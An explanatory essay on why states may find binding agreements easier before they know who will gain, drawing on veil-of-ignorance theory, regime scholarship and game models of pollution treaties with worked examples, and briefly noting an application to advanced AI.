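# Agreeing before the winners are known: uncertainty, timing and lock-in in binding international agreements

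## What does it mean to agree before the winners are known?

Governments sometimes write the rules for a resource, a region or a technology before any of them knows who will profit from it. Some economists and political scientists think this is when agreement is easiest. While no state knows whether it will end up ahead or behind, each has a reason to accept terms it could live with in either position. Once the winners are known, they have a reason to refuse those terms. Scholars developed the idea for constitutions, then applied it to treaties, and the research group Forethought has since applied it to advanced AI.

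Suppose two states face each other across a gulf. Their geologists agree that a single gas field, worth about 100, lies under the water, but they don't know which side of the boundary it is on. If the two governments sign a treaty now to split the revenue equally, each exchanges an even chance of 100 for a certain 50. If they wait instead, and a year later a drilling ship finds the field on the northern side, the same treaty would require the northern state to hand over 50 that it could otherwise keep. The southern state would have little to offer in return beyond a concession on some other matter.

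The claim is that, other things being equal, states reach a binding agreement more readily while none of them knows which will gain and which will lose under it, and that this advantage fades as the answer becomes clear. This does not imply that early agreements are good or that states never agree late.

It also concerns only one kind of uncertainty. Distributional uncertainty means not knowing who will gain or lose, as opposed to how much there is to gain in total. If the two states had known from the start that the gas lay in northern waters, but not whether it was worth 10 or 1,000, they would have been very uncertain, but that would not have helped the southern state. Real negotiations usually involve both kinds, which may be resolved at different times. Uncertainty about whether the other side will cheat is a third kind, and it makes agreement harder. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in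 *The Study of International Regimes*, report the political scientist Robert Keohane's view that international institutions are useful largely because they reduce this uncertainty.

### From a thought experiment to the negotiating table

The idea began as a way of thinking about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what kind of society a person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being any of its members, and concluded that they would want the highest average welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or prospects, or even the odds of being in any position. He argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Both arguments are thought experiments, and nobody has ever actually chosen under such conditions.

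Nine years before Rawls's book, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used a similar ignorance for a more practical purpose in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They wanted to know which voting rules a self-interested person would accept for a community while "wholly uncertain" about his part in its later decisions. One of their examples is an oil pool with many owners drilling into it. Each owner's pumping imposes costs on the rest, so all have a reason to support collective limits. But an owner with more modern equipment than his neighbours may support the limits and then be outvoted on the quotas. No owner can tell in advance how often he will be in the minority, and only a unanimity rule protects him completely. Buchanan and Tullock add that a measure can win unanimous consent without helping everyone directly, as long as those who gain compensate those who lose.

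Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so the reasoning about unanimity carries over well. The point about compensation is harder to reconcile with the claim about timing. If an agreement created a joint gain and bargaining took no time, effort or money, the winners could always secure the losers' consent with a side-payment (money or another concession), and the states could settle as easily after the discovery as before it. On this reasoning, not knowing who will win helps because real bargaining is slow and compensation is hard to arrange. Formal models supply further reasons, several of which involve attitudes to risk.

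Buchanan's theory acquired the word "veil" only later. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan wrote of a veil of uncertainty that arises because rules cover many cases and last a long time. A dairy farmer knows what a cut in milk price supports would cost him, and opposes it. He would find it much harder to work out how a general rule against political interference in any price would affect him, and he might even support it. People in this account know who they are but cannot work out how a broad and durable rule will treat them, and whoever drafts the rule can increase that uncertainty by making the rule broader or more durable. Liberty Fund (2013) calls Buchanan's picture of constitutional choice "less stylized" than Rawls's because uncertainty about the future takes the place of a formal veil.

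A writer for Econlib (2010) granted that real constitution-makers might write some rules behind this thinner veil, but argued that most rules lock in political advantages that somebody already has. The writer cited the US Constitution as evidence and proposed Magna Carta as a new test of the two theories. The objection applies to diplomacy too, since a treaty signed early may simply record what the strong states already hold.

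Oran Young applied the idea of a veil of uncertainty to international relations in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989). He wanted to explain why states succeed in building regimes for some cross-border problems and fail with others that look much the same. A regime, in this literature, is a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures that governs how states deal with one another on a single subject, such as whaling or trade. The usual models of bargaining assume that the parties know who is taking part, which options each of them has and what outcome each option would bring. Young thought real negotiators seldom know these things, so he built an alternative model, called institutional bargaining, which assumes that they don't.

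Young's argument is roughly that when several states must all agree but cannot see the full set of possible outcomes, they put much of their effort into finding arrangements that leave everyone better off (integrative bargaining) and less into splitting a known sum (distributive bargaining). They also expect the institution to be hard to change, so each government has to ask how it would fare under the rules in circumstances it cannot foresee. That pushes all of them towards terms acceptable to states with quite different resources and interests. Young repeated the argument in a 1994 book, but he never supposed that haggling over shares disappears.

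Young's veil hides much less than Rawls's, behind which people do not know their roles in society. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young's veil consists of whatever makes it difficult to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time. A negotiating government knows whether its country is landlocked, rich or armed with nuclear weapons, but it may not know whether a rule on seabed mining will harm its interests in thirty years. This uncertainty can be greater for one state than for another, and it can diminish or disappear over time, so the timing of an agreement matters in a way that it does not behind Rawls's veil.

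In 1989 Young hypothesized that institutional bargaining can succeed only where a veil of uncertainty prevails. His other conditions included a solution that every party regards as fair, a simple and salient formula, credible means of checking compliance, effective leadership, and an outside shock, such as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Young and Gail Osherenko then led an international team that tested these and several further hypotheses on six environmental and resource issues in the Arctic. The issues included fur seals, polar bears, the Svalbard archipelago, and Arctic haze, on which states had formed no regime. The team found evidence against only two of the hypotheses, each in a single case.

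So at most one case counted against the veil hypothesis. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a set of cases with a single failure cannot show much about what separates failure from success. Young and Osherenko themselves called the project a beginning, and Young had dropped the word "only" by 1995. In their survey, Levy and colleagues expect the search for necessary conditions to be largely fruitless, and they accept that states sometimes make deals with a clear sense of what each option would bring.

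By contrast, *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002) concludes that high uncertainty in the early stages worsened domestic disputes over shares of fishing rights inside the 200-mile zones of Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada. A note to the article acknowledges that uncertainty may affect groups with established divisions and unequal power differently from people founding a constitution, the case Buchanan and Rawls wrote about. States negotiating a treaty seem more like the fishermen than the founders, so the veil argument may well apply less to treaties than to constitutions.

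### What binds, and what locks in

A binding agreement here means one that creates legal obligations for the states that accept it, and only for them, whether or not anyone can enforce those obligations. There is no world government to do so. *Regimes as Links Between States* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1997) describes how states instead keep their sovereignty but commit to common standards and accept procedural rules that replace unrestricted unilateral action with joint decisions. The obligations usually reach a company only when its own government writes them into domestic law.

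A rule's legal force does not always match its influence on behaviour. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit rules that do not shape what the parties expect of one another, and give the many truces in Bosnia as an example. The superpowers, by contrast, respected each other's spheres of influence after the Second World War without a written agreement. A legal commitment can still influence debates inside a government. Levy and colleagues also recount Harald Müller's study of the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Agencies in Washington wanted a missile defence that would have breached the treaty, and the Soviet Union was building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. In both governments, the treaty strengthened the position of officials who opposed the breach.

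Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become very hard to reverse. Rules can lock in because institutions are hard to build, so governments often keep a mediocre one rather than start again. The United States took the lead in creating the GATT trade regime in the 1940s, when its economy dominated the world, and the regime outlasted that dominance. The members of the Baltic environmental regime cancelled none of its consultative meetings during the East–West tensions of 1979 to 1984. But lock-in has limits, and Nazi Germany abandoned almost all the institutional commitments of the Weimar Republic. When an agreement is made in ignorance, durability makes the promise worth having but also preserves the mistakes. Levy and colleagues expect regimes without a procedure for revising their rules to prove brittle when circumstances change.

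A winner can also become locked in. Suppose one state's gains from a resource or a technology put it so far ahead that its rivals can neither offer nor threaten anything it cares about. No later rule will then constrain it unless it consents, and it has no reason to. In a milder version, which game theorists call the suasion game, one party is content with the status quo and the aggrieved party can move it only by threats or promises, neither of which would work on a dominant state. States that agree early gain some protection against a locked-in winner but accept the risk of locking in a rule.

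### Other explanations for the same pattern

Suppose the record does show states agreeing early and quarrelling later. The veil would explain that, but so would at least three other things.

The stakes may have been low or distant. Young points out in *The Arctic in World Affairs* (1989) that when states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, the region had no major military deployment and no industry or commerce apart from some residual whaling, which the negotiators ignored. Demilitarising the continent mostly meant recognising the existing situation. States readily give up what they do not expect to want soon, even if they can guess who would get it. On this account, agreement should become harder as the stakes rise, whether or not anyone knows who will win. If uncertainty about the winner is what matters, agreement should remain possible even at high stakes until the winner is known.

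Perhaps nobody had organised to object. Antarctica has no permanent population, so diplomats and scientists in distant capitals could settle its affairs without thinking about local reactions. The Arctic, as Young describes it in the same work, already had large industrial operations, strategic weapons and Native peoples who demanded a say. This rival explanation is hard to separate from the veil, because firms and communities tend to organise at about the time they learn what they stand to win or lose. The difference matters in practice, though, because an industry can form a lobby while its country's prospects are still quite unclear, and agreement would then become harder before the uncertainty ended.

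An agreement may also seem early only because its text is too vague to divide anything. Negotiators can sign a general principle, announce a success and decide later who gets what. Young observed something close to this in the talks on an International Arctic Science Committee. The participants could not settle whether it should be an open scientific body or one with a special role for the Arctic states, and he thought they might leave part of that problem to the implementation phase so they could announce the committee sooner. The same governments bargained hard over benefits they could see. The Soviet Union tried to have the committee founded on its own soil, the United States manoeuvred to prevent it, and the Nordic countries competed for the secretariat.

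Four questions, put to every case alike, help to keep these explanations apart.

1. What was unknown at signing? It matters whether governments were unsure who would gain, or only how much there was to gain.
2. What did the text divide up? If it allocated no money, territory, rights or restraints, then nobody had to give anything up, and early consent proves little.
3. What changed as the winners became known? They may have refused to ratify, left, reopened the terms, or gone on complying at a cost to themselves.
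4. What else could explain the outcome? Low stakes, missing lobbies and vague wording are the usual candidates, along with the possibility that the agreement wrote down an advantage some state already had.

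## Why would not knowing who gains make agreement easier?

The two states in the gas-field example could sign before the drilling ship arrives for any of three reasons. They may dislike the gamble and want to insure against losing it. They may each expect the treaty to leave them better off on average. Or they may not know which of several possible treaties would suit their own side, so they look for one they could accept whichever side has the gas. These reasons rest on different assumptions, and only the insurance argument requires governments to be averse to risk.

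### Insurance against losing

Suppose two states will soon learn which of them gets 100 units of a resource and which gets 25, and each has an even chance of getting more. A risk-averse state prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that each state values any amount at its square root. Then 100 units are worth 10 and 25 are worth 5, so the gamble is worth 7.5 on average. An equal split would give each state 62.5 units for certain, worth about 7.91. Before they learn who gets more, both states therefore prefer the split, even though it doesn't increase the total.

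Each state would value the gamble as much as a certain 56.25 (7.5 squared), which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The deal is therefore worth 6.25 units to each state. A state that cared only about averages would value the gamble at 62.5 and have no reason to make the deal. The same applies to the gas treaty.

Once the states know the result, the winner has no reason to agree, as in the gas-field example. If they learn only that one state is the favourite, with probability p of getting the 100, that state will refuse an equal split once p passes about 58 per cent. Some unequal split will still suit both, because their joint gain from insuring is 50p(1 − p) units, which is 12.5 at even odds, 12 at 60 per cent, 4.5 at 90 per cent and zero at certainty. Governments that regard an equal split as the only fair one will therefore lose their chance to agree much sooner than governments willing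 to negotiate shares that follow the odds, which can still reach a deal until the result is almost certain.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), imagined people who hold claims to corn, some of which pay out in one state of the world and some in another. He asked what would happen if somebody announced the true state of the world before they had traded. If everyone held the same claims, the news would be useless, since nobody would have a reason to trade. If their holdings differed, the news would do harm, because it would make some people rich and others poor before they could share the risk. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. In the example above, each state would pay up to 6.25 units to keep the survey ship in port until both had signed.

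Other economists later made this point more exact. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, gives a condition under which better information makes everyone in such a market worse off. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, weigh this "Hirshleifer effect" against the more familiar "Blackwell effect", that people who know more make better decisions. Hirshleifer had already accepted that his conclusion weakens once production can respond to new information. This qualification is serious for treaties, because governments that wait may learn where to drill or whether a pollutant does any harm, and that knowledge could be worth more than the insurance they give up.

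The insurance argument also assumes that the parties roughly agree on the odds. Suppose each state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting the 100. Each will then insist on at least 64 units, which adds up to more than the 125 available. Hirshleifer noticed that people who disagree in this way may even pay to have the truth revealed, since each expects it to favour him. He compared them to racehorse owners who jointly stage a race, even though it costs far more than it is worth to know which horse is fastest.

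Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the insurance argument to great powers that do not know which of them will dominate through AI.

### When nobody expects to lose

Countries may not need an insurance motive to agree to a treaty that creates a joint gain. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, built a simple model of this kind of problem, using acid rain as the case. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, describes Helm's model as a two-country model that confirms Oran Young's hypothesis, but complains that it leaves unclear how the veil helps. Kolstad's own two-country model is more explicit about this.

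Each country chooses how much pollution to cut. Country A cuts q_A and country B cuts q_B, and both benefit from the total, whoever does the cutting. The payoff to country i is

h_i(q_A + q_B) − c·q_i²/2

where h_i is the benefit it gets from each unit cut and c determines how expensive cutting is. Nobody knows the benefits at the start. Each h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The countries are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c be 1 for both.

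A country acting alone cuts until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains, so it cuts h_i and ignores the benefit to its neighbour. To maximise the joint payoff, each country would have to count both benefits and cut h_A + h_B. Moving from acting alone to full cooperation changes country i's payoff by h_i² − h_j²/2, where j is the other country. The average value of h² is 1/3, so before the benefits are known each country expects to gain 1/3 − 1/6, or 1/6, and needs no side-payment to sign.

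Now suppose the benefits turn out to be 0.2 and 0.9.

| | Low-benefit country (h = 0.2) | High-benefit country (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut when acting alone | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Payoff when acting alone | 0.200 | 0.585 |
| Cut under full cooperation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Payoff under full cooperation | −0.165 | 1.375 |
| Change in payoff | −0.365 | +0.790 |

The low-benefit country would have to cut more than five times as much as it wants to, mostly for its neighbour's sake. It is fairly typical for one country to lose from full cooperation. This happens whenever its benefit is less than about 71 per cent of the other's, which is also the case in about 71 per cent of draws. The two countries never both lose.

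Kolstad measures how difficult an agreement is by the smallest side-payment that would persuade a reluctant country to join. This payment is zero before the draw. After the draw, it averages about 0.118 over all draws, or 0.167 over those in which a country loses. The formulas in his article give 0.138 or 0.414 for this case, depending on the equation. The integral behind the 0.138 figure includes draws in which no payment is due. Integrating only over draws with a loser gives 1/(6√2), or about 0.118. The correction doesn't change his conclusion, which requires only that the number be positive.

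A country that signs early can set its possible losses against its possible gains. Once the outcome is known, a country that loses wants full compensation, because the gains it might have had no longer count. So for any given treaty, the average payment needed afterwards is at least as large as the payment needed beforehand, whatever the distribution of benefits. The model adds a sense of how large the difference might be.

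Differences that the countries already know about can undo the result. Suppose cutting is three times as expensive in one country as in the other (c of 1 and 3). The efficient plan gives three-quarters of the cutting to the cheaper country, which expects to lose about 0.056 even before the draw, while its neighbour expects to gain about 0.278. In this model, any country whose costs are less than half the other's expects to lose. Waiting would still roughly double the payment needed, to an average of 0.112, so uncertainty helps, but even the early treaty now requires a payment. This may be the more realistic case, because governments usually know a good deal about their own power stations.

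A sufficiently risk-averse government would refuse to sign a treaty like this one, even though it would raise the country's average payoff. With equal costs, a country acting alone never gets a payoff below zero. Under full cooperation, its payoff could be −0.5 if it turns out to gain nothing from cleaner air while its neighbour gains as much as possible.

### What if the countries could pay each other?

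Kolstad rules out side-payments, which are direct payments between countries, and contingent agreements, whose obligations depend on how events turn out. He says that allowing either would largely eliminate the bargaining problem, but that politics makes side-payments very difficult and contingent agreements unlikely.

Full cooperation always raises the joint payoff, by (h_A² + h_B²)/2, so the winner can always compensate the loser and still gain. In the worked example, the high-benefit country could pay 0.365 and still be 0.425 better off. If such payments were easy to make, Kolstad's reason for signing early would disappear.

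In practice, payments between countries are possible but can be difficult to arrange. Kolstad points out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer provides for payments to developing countries, and that the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, through which rich countries fund emission cuts in poor ones, is in effect a side payment. Governments can also compensate each other with concessions on other issues. Canada reportedly received a good deal on developing the Columbia River in exchange for better defence support to the United States. However, one of the United States' main objections to Kyoto was that it would mean payments to Russia. Kolstad's result is best read as a claim about how much compensation remains to be arranged, rather than the stronger claim that late agreement fails.

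A late agreement could also succeed on a smaller scale without any payment. Suppose two countries have benefits of 0.2 and 0.9, and each cuts 0.2 more than it would alone. The low-benefit country would gain 0.02 and the high-benefit country 0.16. Both would sign, although their combined gain would be less than half of that from full cooperation. Kolstad compares only full cooperation with none, but he warns that delay is particularly harmful if it results in a second-best agreement. In his model, waiting makes an ambitious treaty harder to reach, but a modest one remains possible in almost any circumstances.

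The countries could also sign early on contingent terms, under which whichever turned out to benefit little would cut less or receive money. They could write the terms so that neither lost however the benefits turned out, which would give both less reason to regret the treaty later. Kolstad's calculation already includes some of this flexibility, because the expected gain of 1/6 assumes that the cuts will match the benefits once these are known. If the governments have to fix their cuts in the treaty beforehand, each promises a cut of 1, compared with the 0.5 it would make alone with the same information, and the expected gain falls to 1/8. They would still sign without a side-payment.

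The insurance argument depends on side-payments, which Kolstad excludes. When two states agree in advance to split 125 units equally, they are promising that whoever wins will pay the other 37.5. Once the winner is known, easy payments would not make this deal possible, because moving units from winner to loser creates no joint gain from which to reward the winner. So if governments could pay each other freely, only the insurance reason for signing early would remain, and if they could not pay at all, only Kolstad's would. A treaty to share revenue and a treaty to restrain pollution may therefore both be easier to sign early, but for different reasons, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

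### Choosing a rule that suits any position

Kolstad considers two countries facing a single proposal. Negotiators usually face several, and they can deadlock over which to adopt even when each would be better than no agreement. Not knowing who will gain helps here too, because it puts the parties in the same position, so they rank the proposals in the same order.

In the pollution model, two countries could adopt the equal cuts of full cooperation, or a rule under which each doubles what it would have cut alone. The total cut is the same under both rules. Before the benefits are known, each country expects to gain 1/6 from equal cuts and 1/12 from doubling, so both choose equal cuts, even though neither is risk-averse. If the benefits turn out to be 0.2 and 0.9, the low-benefit country would gain 0.16 from doubling and lose 0.365 from equal cuts, while the high-benefit country would lose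 0.225 from doubling and gain 0.79 from equal cuts. They now want opposite rules, and each can appeal to a respectable principle.

Buchanan and Tullock reason this way in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. Their constitution-makers are uncertain how the rules will affect them, so they have no separate interest to push, much like players who settle the rules of a game before playing it. To profit from a slanted rule, a person would have to foresee which issues will come up and how a neutral rule would settle them. He would also need to know of another rule that served him better on some of those issues, be confident that his gains there would outweigh his losses elsewhere, and get everyone else's consent. Buchanan and Tullock think people can often foresee the issues and their outcomes, but would need to be almost omniscient to weigh up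 the whole series of decisions.

That weighing is much easier for a treaty on one subject than for a constitution. A government negotiating over a single fishery or mineral may need to predict only a handful of decisions, so it has a better chance of spotting the rule that favours it. Econlib recounts Buchanan's everyday example of the law on liability for accidents. A driver may know a lot about himself but can't tell whether he will cause the next accident or be its victim, so he has reason to want a sensible rule. A haulage company has a much better idea of which side it will usually be on, and so would a country with a large tanker fleet if the subject were oil spills.

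*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* says that members of a dominant group who know they are dominant would have no economic reason to give others an equal part in decisions, and that its analysis has little relevance where one predictable coalition starts with a clear advantage. Buchanan and Tullock add that the problem shrinks if people can move between groups. Power also shifts among states, but usually over decades, so a great power might accept a fair rule meant to last fifty years and reject the same rule for five.

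Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, finds several rules in the US Constitution that make it uncertain who will gain. Congress may not pass laws that punish named individuals or past acts, so legislators have to write general rules without knowing exactly whom they will affect. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election, by which time some of the members who voted for it may have lost their seats. Treaty drafters could create similar uncertainty by delaying the date on which obligations begin.

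Vermeule thinks such devices have two drawbacks. They deprive decision-makers of information that might have improved the decision, and they weaken the motive to decide anything. With some qualifications, he considers a weaker motive good in a legislature, whose energy the framers feared, but bad in an executive, which they wanted to be active. In diplomacy it seems mostly bad. A government that cannot tell whether a treaty will help or hurt it has little reason to obstruct the talks, but it may also have little reason to spend money and political capital on completing them.

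The argument for a shared ranking does not depend on the parties' attitudes to risk, but those attitudes do affect which rule they choose. Suppose one rule would leave the winner with 100 and the loser with 25, and another would give each party 60. Parties who maximise their average prefer the unequal rule, which averages 62.5. Those who value amounts at their square root prefer 60 each, as does anyone who follows Rawls and looks only at the worst outcome. Two parties with the same outlook will agree in any of these cases, but a cautious state and one more willing to take risks could prefer different rules even if they know equally little about who will win. Vermeule plays down such disagreements because constitutional rules of this kind aim only to prevent crude self-dealing, which every plausible standard of impartiality condemns. That reasoning does not extend to treaties that divide something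 valuable.

Parties may also disagree about what a rule will do. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, distinguish between what people want from a rule and their theories of how it will work. Uncertainty about their future position can bring people's interests together but still leave them with different theories, and they can resolve those differences only through discussion and evidence. That evidence may also reveal who stands to gain from the rule.

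In international talks, it can be hard to tell disagreement about the facts from disagreement about who gains. Helm doubts the usual assumption that all countries start from the same beliefs, because their scientific and cultural backgrounds differ so much. In his model, which drops that assumption, countries can use the veil of uncertainty to hide their distributional interests. A government that expects to lose from cutting sulphur can say it doubts the science, and the others can't easily tell whether it is sincere. Helm uses the model to illustrate the negotiations that led to the first Sulphur Protocol, a treaty against acid rain.

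## Does the advantage survive when countries can stay out?

In Kolstad's two-country model, there is no treaty if either country refuses. With three or more countries, one can stay out while the others sign and still enjoy the cleaner air they pay for. This free-riding can tempt even a country that would gain from joining.

Economists study the problem with a two-stage game. In the first stage, each country decides whether to join an agreement, anticipating what would happen in the second. In the second stage, the members choose the cuts that maximize their combined payoff, and each outsider chooses the cuts that maximize its own. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Most versions assume risk-neutral governments, which place no value on insurance.

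### Three countries

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, put uncertainty about the winners into a game of this kind. Country i's payoff has the same form as in Kolstad's model:

θ_i·(total cuts) − y_i²/2

where y_i is its own cut and θ_i is its benefit per unit cut. Suppose the three benefits will be 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country will get which. They always add up to 6, so the only uncertainty is about who gains. As before, a country acting alone cuts its own θ, and a member cuts the sum of the members' θs.

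Before learning, each country expects a θ of 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 and expects 2 × 18 − 18, or 18. If nobody cooperates, each cuts 2 and expects 10. If one country leaves and the other two keep cooperating, those two cut 4 each, and the leaver cuts 2 and expects 2 × 10 − 2, also 18. Staying and leaving are therefore equally good, so the agreement holds only under the convention that an indifferent country joins.

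After learning, the payoffs are very unequal.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| This country leaves, the other two carry on | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | 51 |
| Nobody cooperates | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

The country with the lowest benefit leaves the agreement, since it would get 10.5 outside and nothing inside. The other two don't stay together either, because the middle country would get 9.5 in that pair and 10 if both acted alone. The low-benefit country also prefers having nobody cooperate, which gives it 5.5, to a pair with the middle country (4.5) or the high-benefit one (2). All three end up acting alone, and their combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin conclude that countries should negotiate early, while their circumstances still look similar, and that better scientific information may do harm.

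Side-payments can make the late agreement worth joining for all three countries. They would need a total payoff of 51 to be as well off inside as they would be by leaving, and the agreement produces 54. If the high-benefit country pays 11.5 to the low-benefit country and 1 to the middle one, the payoffs become 11.5 for the low-benefit country, 19 for the middle one and 23.5 for the high-benefit one. Each country is then 1 better off than it would be by leaving.

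The same 3 units of surplus can support an early agreement without the payment of 12.5 that a later one would need. Suppose the countries sign before learning but set their cuts afterwards. Because they are still uncertain when they sign, each expects 18 (a third of 54) from joining and 17 (a third of 51) from staying out, so the tie disappears and all three have a reason to join.

### More countries, same small coalition

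Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, extended the game to any number of countries, with benefits running from 1 up to the number of countries. Before learning, the stable coalition has three members however many countries there are. If a coalition has m members who all expect the same benefit θ, a member that stays rather than leaves gains

(m − 1)(3 − m)·θ²/2

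This is positive for a coalition of two, zero for three and negative for four. A larger coalition cuts more, which makes staying out more attractive.

Once countries have learned their benefits, only the two with the highest benefits cooperate if there are at least four countries. Two countries cooperate only if the smaller benefit is at least about 71 per cent of the larger, the same condition as in Kolstad's model. Benefits of 3 and 4 meet this condition, but benefits of 2 and 3 narrowly fail, which is why the three-country game ended with no agreement.

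With ten countries, the formulas give these results:

| | Members | Expected total cut | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates or learns | 0 | 55 | 2,874 |
| Learn, then decide whether to join | 2 | 74 | 3,607 |
| Join, then learn, then set cuts | 3 | 88 | 4,268 |
| Join and set cuts without ever learning | 3 | 88 | 4,326 |
| Everyone cooperates | 10 | 550 | 15,125 |

Signing early, behind the veil of uncertainty, reduces the free-riding problem slightly but does not come close to solving it. It raises the total payoff by nearly a fifth, but seven countries still stay out, and it achieves less than a third of what full cooperation would.

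Countries that never learn do slightly better than those that sign and then learn, even though the coalition is the same size. In this version, all ten countries have the same costs, and each extra unit of cuts costs more than the last, so the cheapest way to reach a given total is to spread the cuts evenly. Countries that know their own benefits spread the cuts unevenly, so they pay more for the same total.

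### When does signing early help?

In these models, signing early helps when countries look alike beforehand but later turn out to differ, and cannot easily pay one another. Finus and Pintassilgo found this by varying what was uncertain and by allowing side-payments. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (2009) added a case in which both the total benefit and its distribution are uncertain.

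The table below compares the expected total payoff when countries join before learning the facts with the payoff when they join afterwards. In both cases, countries know the facts by the time they set their cuts.

| What is uncertain | Without side-payments | With side-payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Early is better | Equal up to 8 countries, late is better from 9 |
| The total benefit only | Equal | Equal |
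| Who has high costs | Early is better | Equal |
| The total benefit and who gets it | Early is better up to 31 countries, late from 32 | Equal up to 4 countries, late is better from 5 |

When only the total benefit is uncertain, every country turns out the same, so learning creates no losers and three countries join no matter when they negotiate. Learning before setting the cuts therefore helps. Countries that set their cuts without knowing the benefit sometimes cut too much and sometimes too little, and these mistakes do not cancel out because costs rise steeply.

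The result is more mixed when costs are uncertain. Without payments, three countries join before learning their costs and only two join afterwards, which favours signing early. But waiting reveals who can cut cheaply. With eight or more countries, this knowledge is worth more than the third member, and a treaty that fixes the cuts in advance does worse than waiting. A government that doesn't know its costs should therefore prefer an early treaty with adjustable obligations to one with fixed numbers. When both the total benefit and its distribution are uncertain, waiting does better than a fixed early treaty if there are 29 or more countries.

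Side-payments can reverse the result because a country with much to gain can afford to pay several others that have little to gain. Leaving aside what members get from outsiders' cuts, a coalition of four countries with benefits of 1, 2, 3 and 8 would earn 392 but need 393 to keep everyone in. If the largest benefit were 9 instead, the coalition would earn 450 and need only 437.5. Before learning, all four countries would look the same, and none would have a reason to pay the others. This is why waiting starts to produce larger coalitions once there are nine countries. From ten countries, waiting also does better than fixing the cuts before learning.

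Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) conclude that the conditions under which uncertainty helps are "the exception rather than the rule". That seems too strong as a judgement about when to sign. Without side-payments, signing early is at least as good as waiting in every row of the table for groups of up to 31 countries, though with side-payments it is never better. Finus and Pintassilgo treat these payments as costless to arrange, which they call an optimistic view. So whether an advantage from signing early is the exception depends mostly on how easily governments can compensate one another.

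All these results also assume that a country cannot leave once it has learned its position. In the three-country example, an early signatory that turned out to have a benefit of 1 would get nothing by staying, but could get 10.5 by leaving.

### Regions that already differ

Real countries' expected costs and benefits differ from the start. Dellink and Finus (2009), in *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, included these differences in a climate model with twelve world regions, including the United States, China and India. They drew 20,000 sets of possible values and repeated the exercise under five sets of assumptions. The percentages below are averages across the five, and show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the stable coalitions achieved.

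| | Without side-payments | With side-payments |
|---|---|---|
| Never learn | 2.7% | 26.3% |
| Join, then learn | 4.0% | 38.7% |
| Learn, then join | 1.2% | 63.3% |

Dellink and Finus present this as good news for learning, and global welfare was higher with learning than without it under all five sets of assumptions. Much of that improvement came from regions choosing more suitable cuts, not from treaties. Even when no regions cooperated, those that knew the facts did 37 per cent better on average than those that didn't. This also explains how, without payments, regions that learned first could cooperate least and still end up better off than regions that never learned.

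The results on timing match the simpler models. It was best to join first and learn afterwards when there were no payments, and to learn first when there were. But payments mattered far more than timing: the worst result with them was more than six times the best result without them. Dellink and Finus warn that some of their inputs are guesses, so the ranking of the results is more reliable than the percentages.

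### What happens when a country leaves

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries, but did not find the advantage they reported. He allowed side-payments and asked only whether an agreement including every country could be stable.

If the others keep cooperating after a country leaves, an early agreement among four or more countries always fails, but a late one can succeed if the countries turn out to be different enough. In one of Fujita's four-country examples, full cooperation is worth 2 in total. Before the countries learn their shares of the benefit, they would need a total of about 2.38 to stay in, so an early agreement fails. If the shares turn out to be 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, they need 2.25, and a late agreement fails too. If the shares are 10, 10,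 20 and 60 per cent, they need only 1.95, and the late agreement holds.

If the other countries instead go back to acting alone when one leaves, an agreement among all countries can hold both before and after learning. Fujita concludes that timing has no significant effect and that Na and Shin's result is questionable.

Fujita's own result depends on side-payments, though. In the three-country example, the low-benefit country would leave a late agreement even if its departure ended all cooperation, because it would get 5.5 outside and nothing inside. Before learning, the threat of ending cooperation would persuade it to stay, since it would expect 18 inside and 10 outside. But the threat may not be believable, because the two remaining countries would expect 12 each if they kept cooperating and 10 each if they carried it out. Fujita had not seen any global environmental agreement with a rule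 that ends cooperation when one country leaves.

### Ignorance that helps for another reason

Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found in 2008 and 2011 that learning usually lowers the total payoff, even when every country faces the same damage. Their model works differently, because each country in effect cuts either all of its emissions or none.

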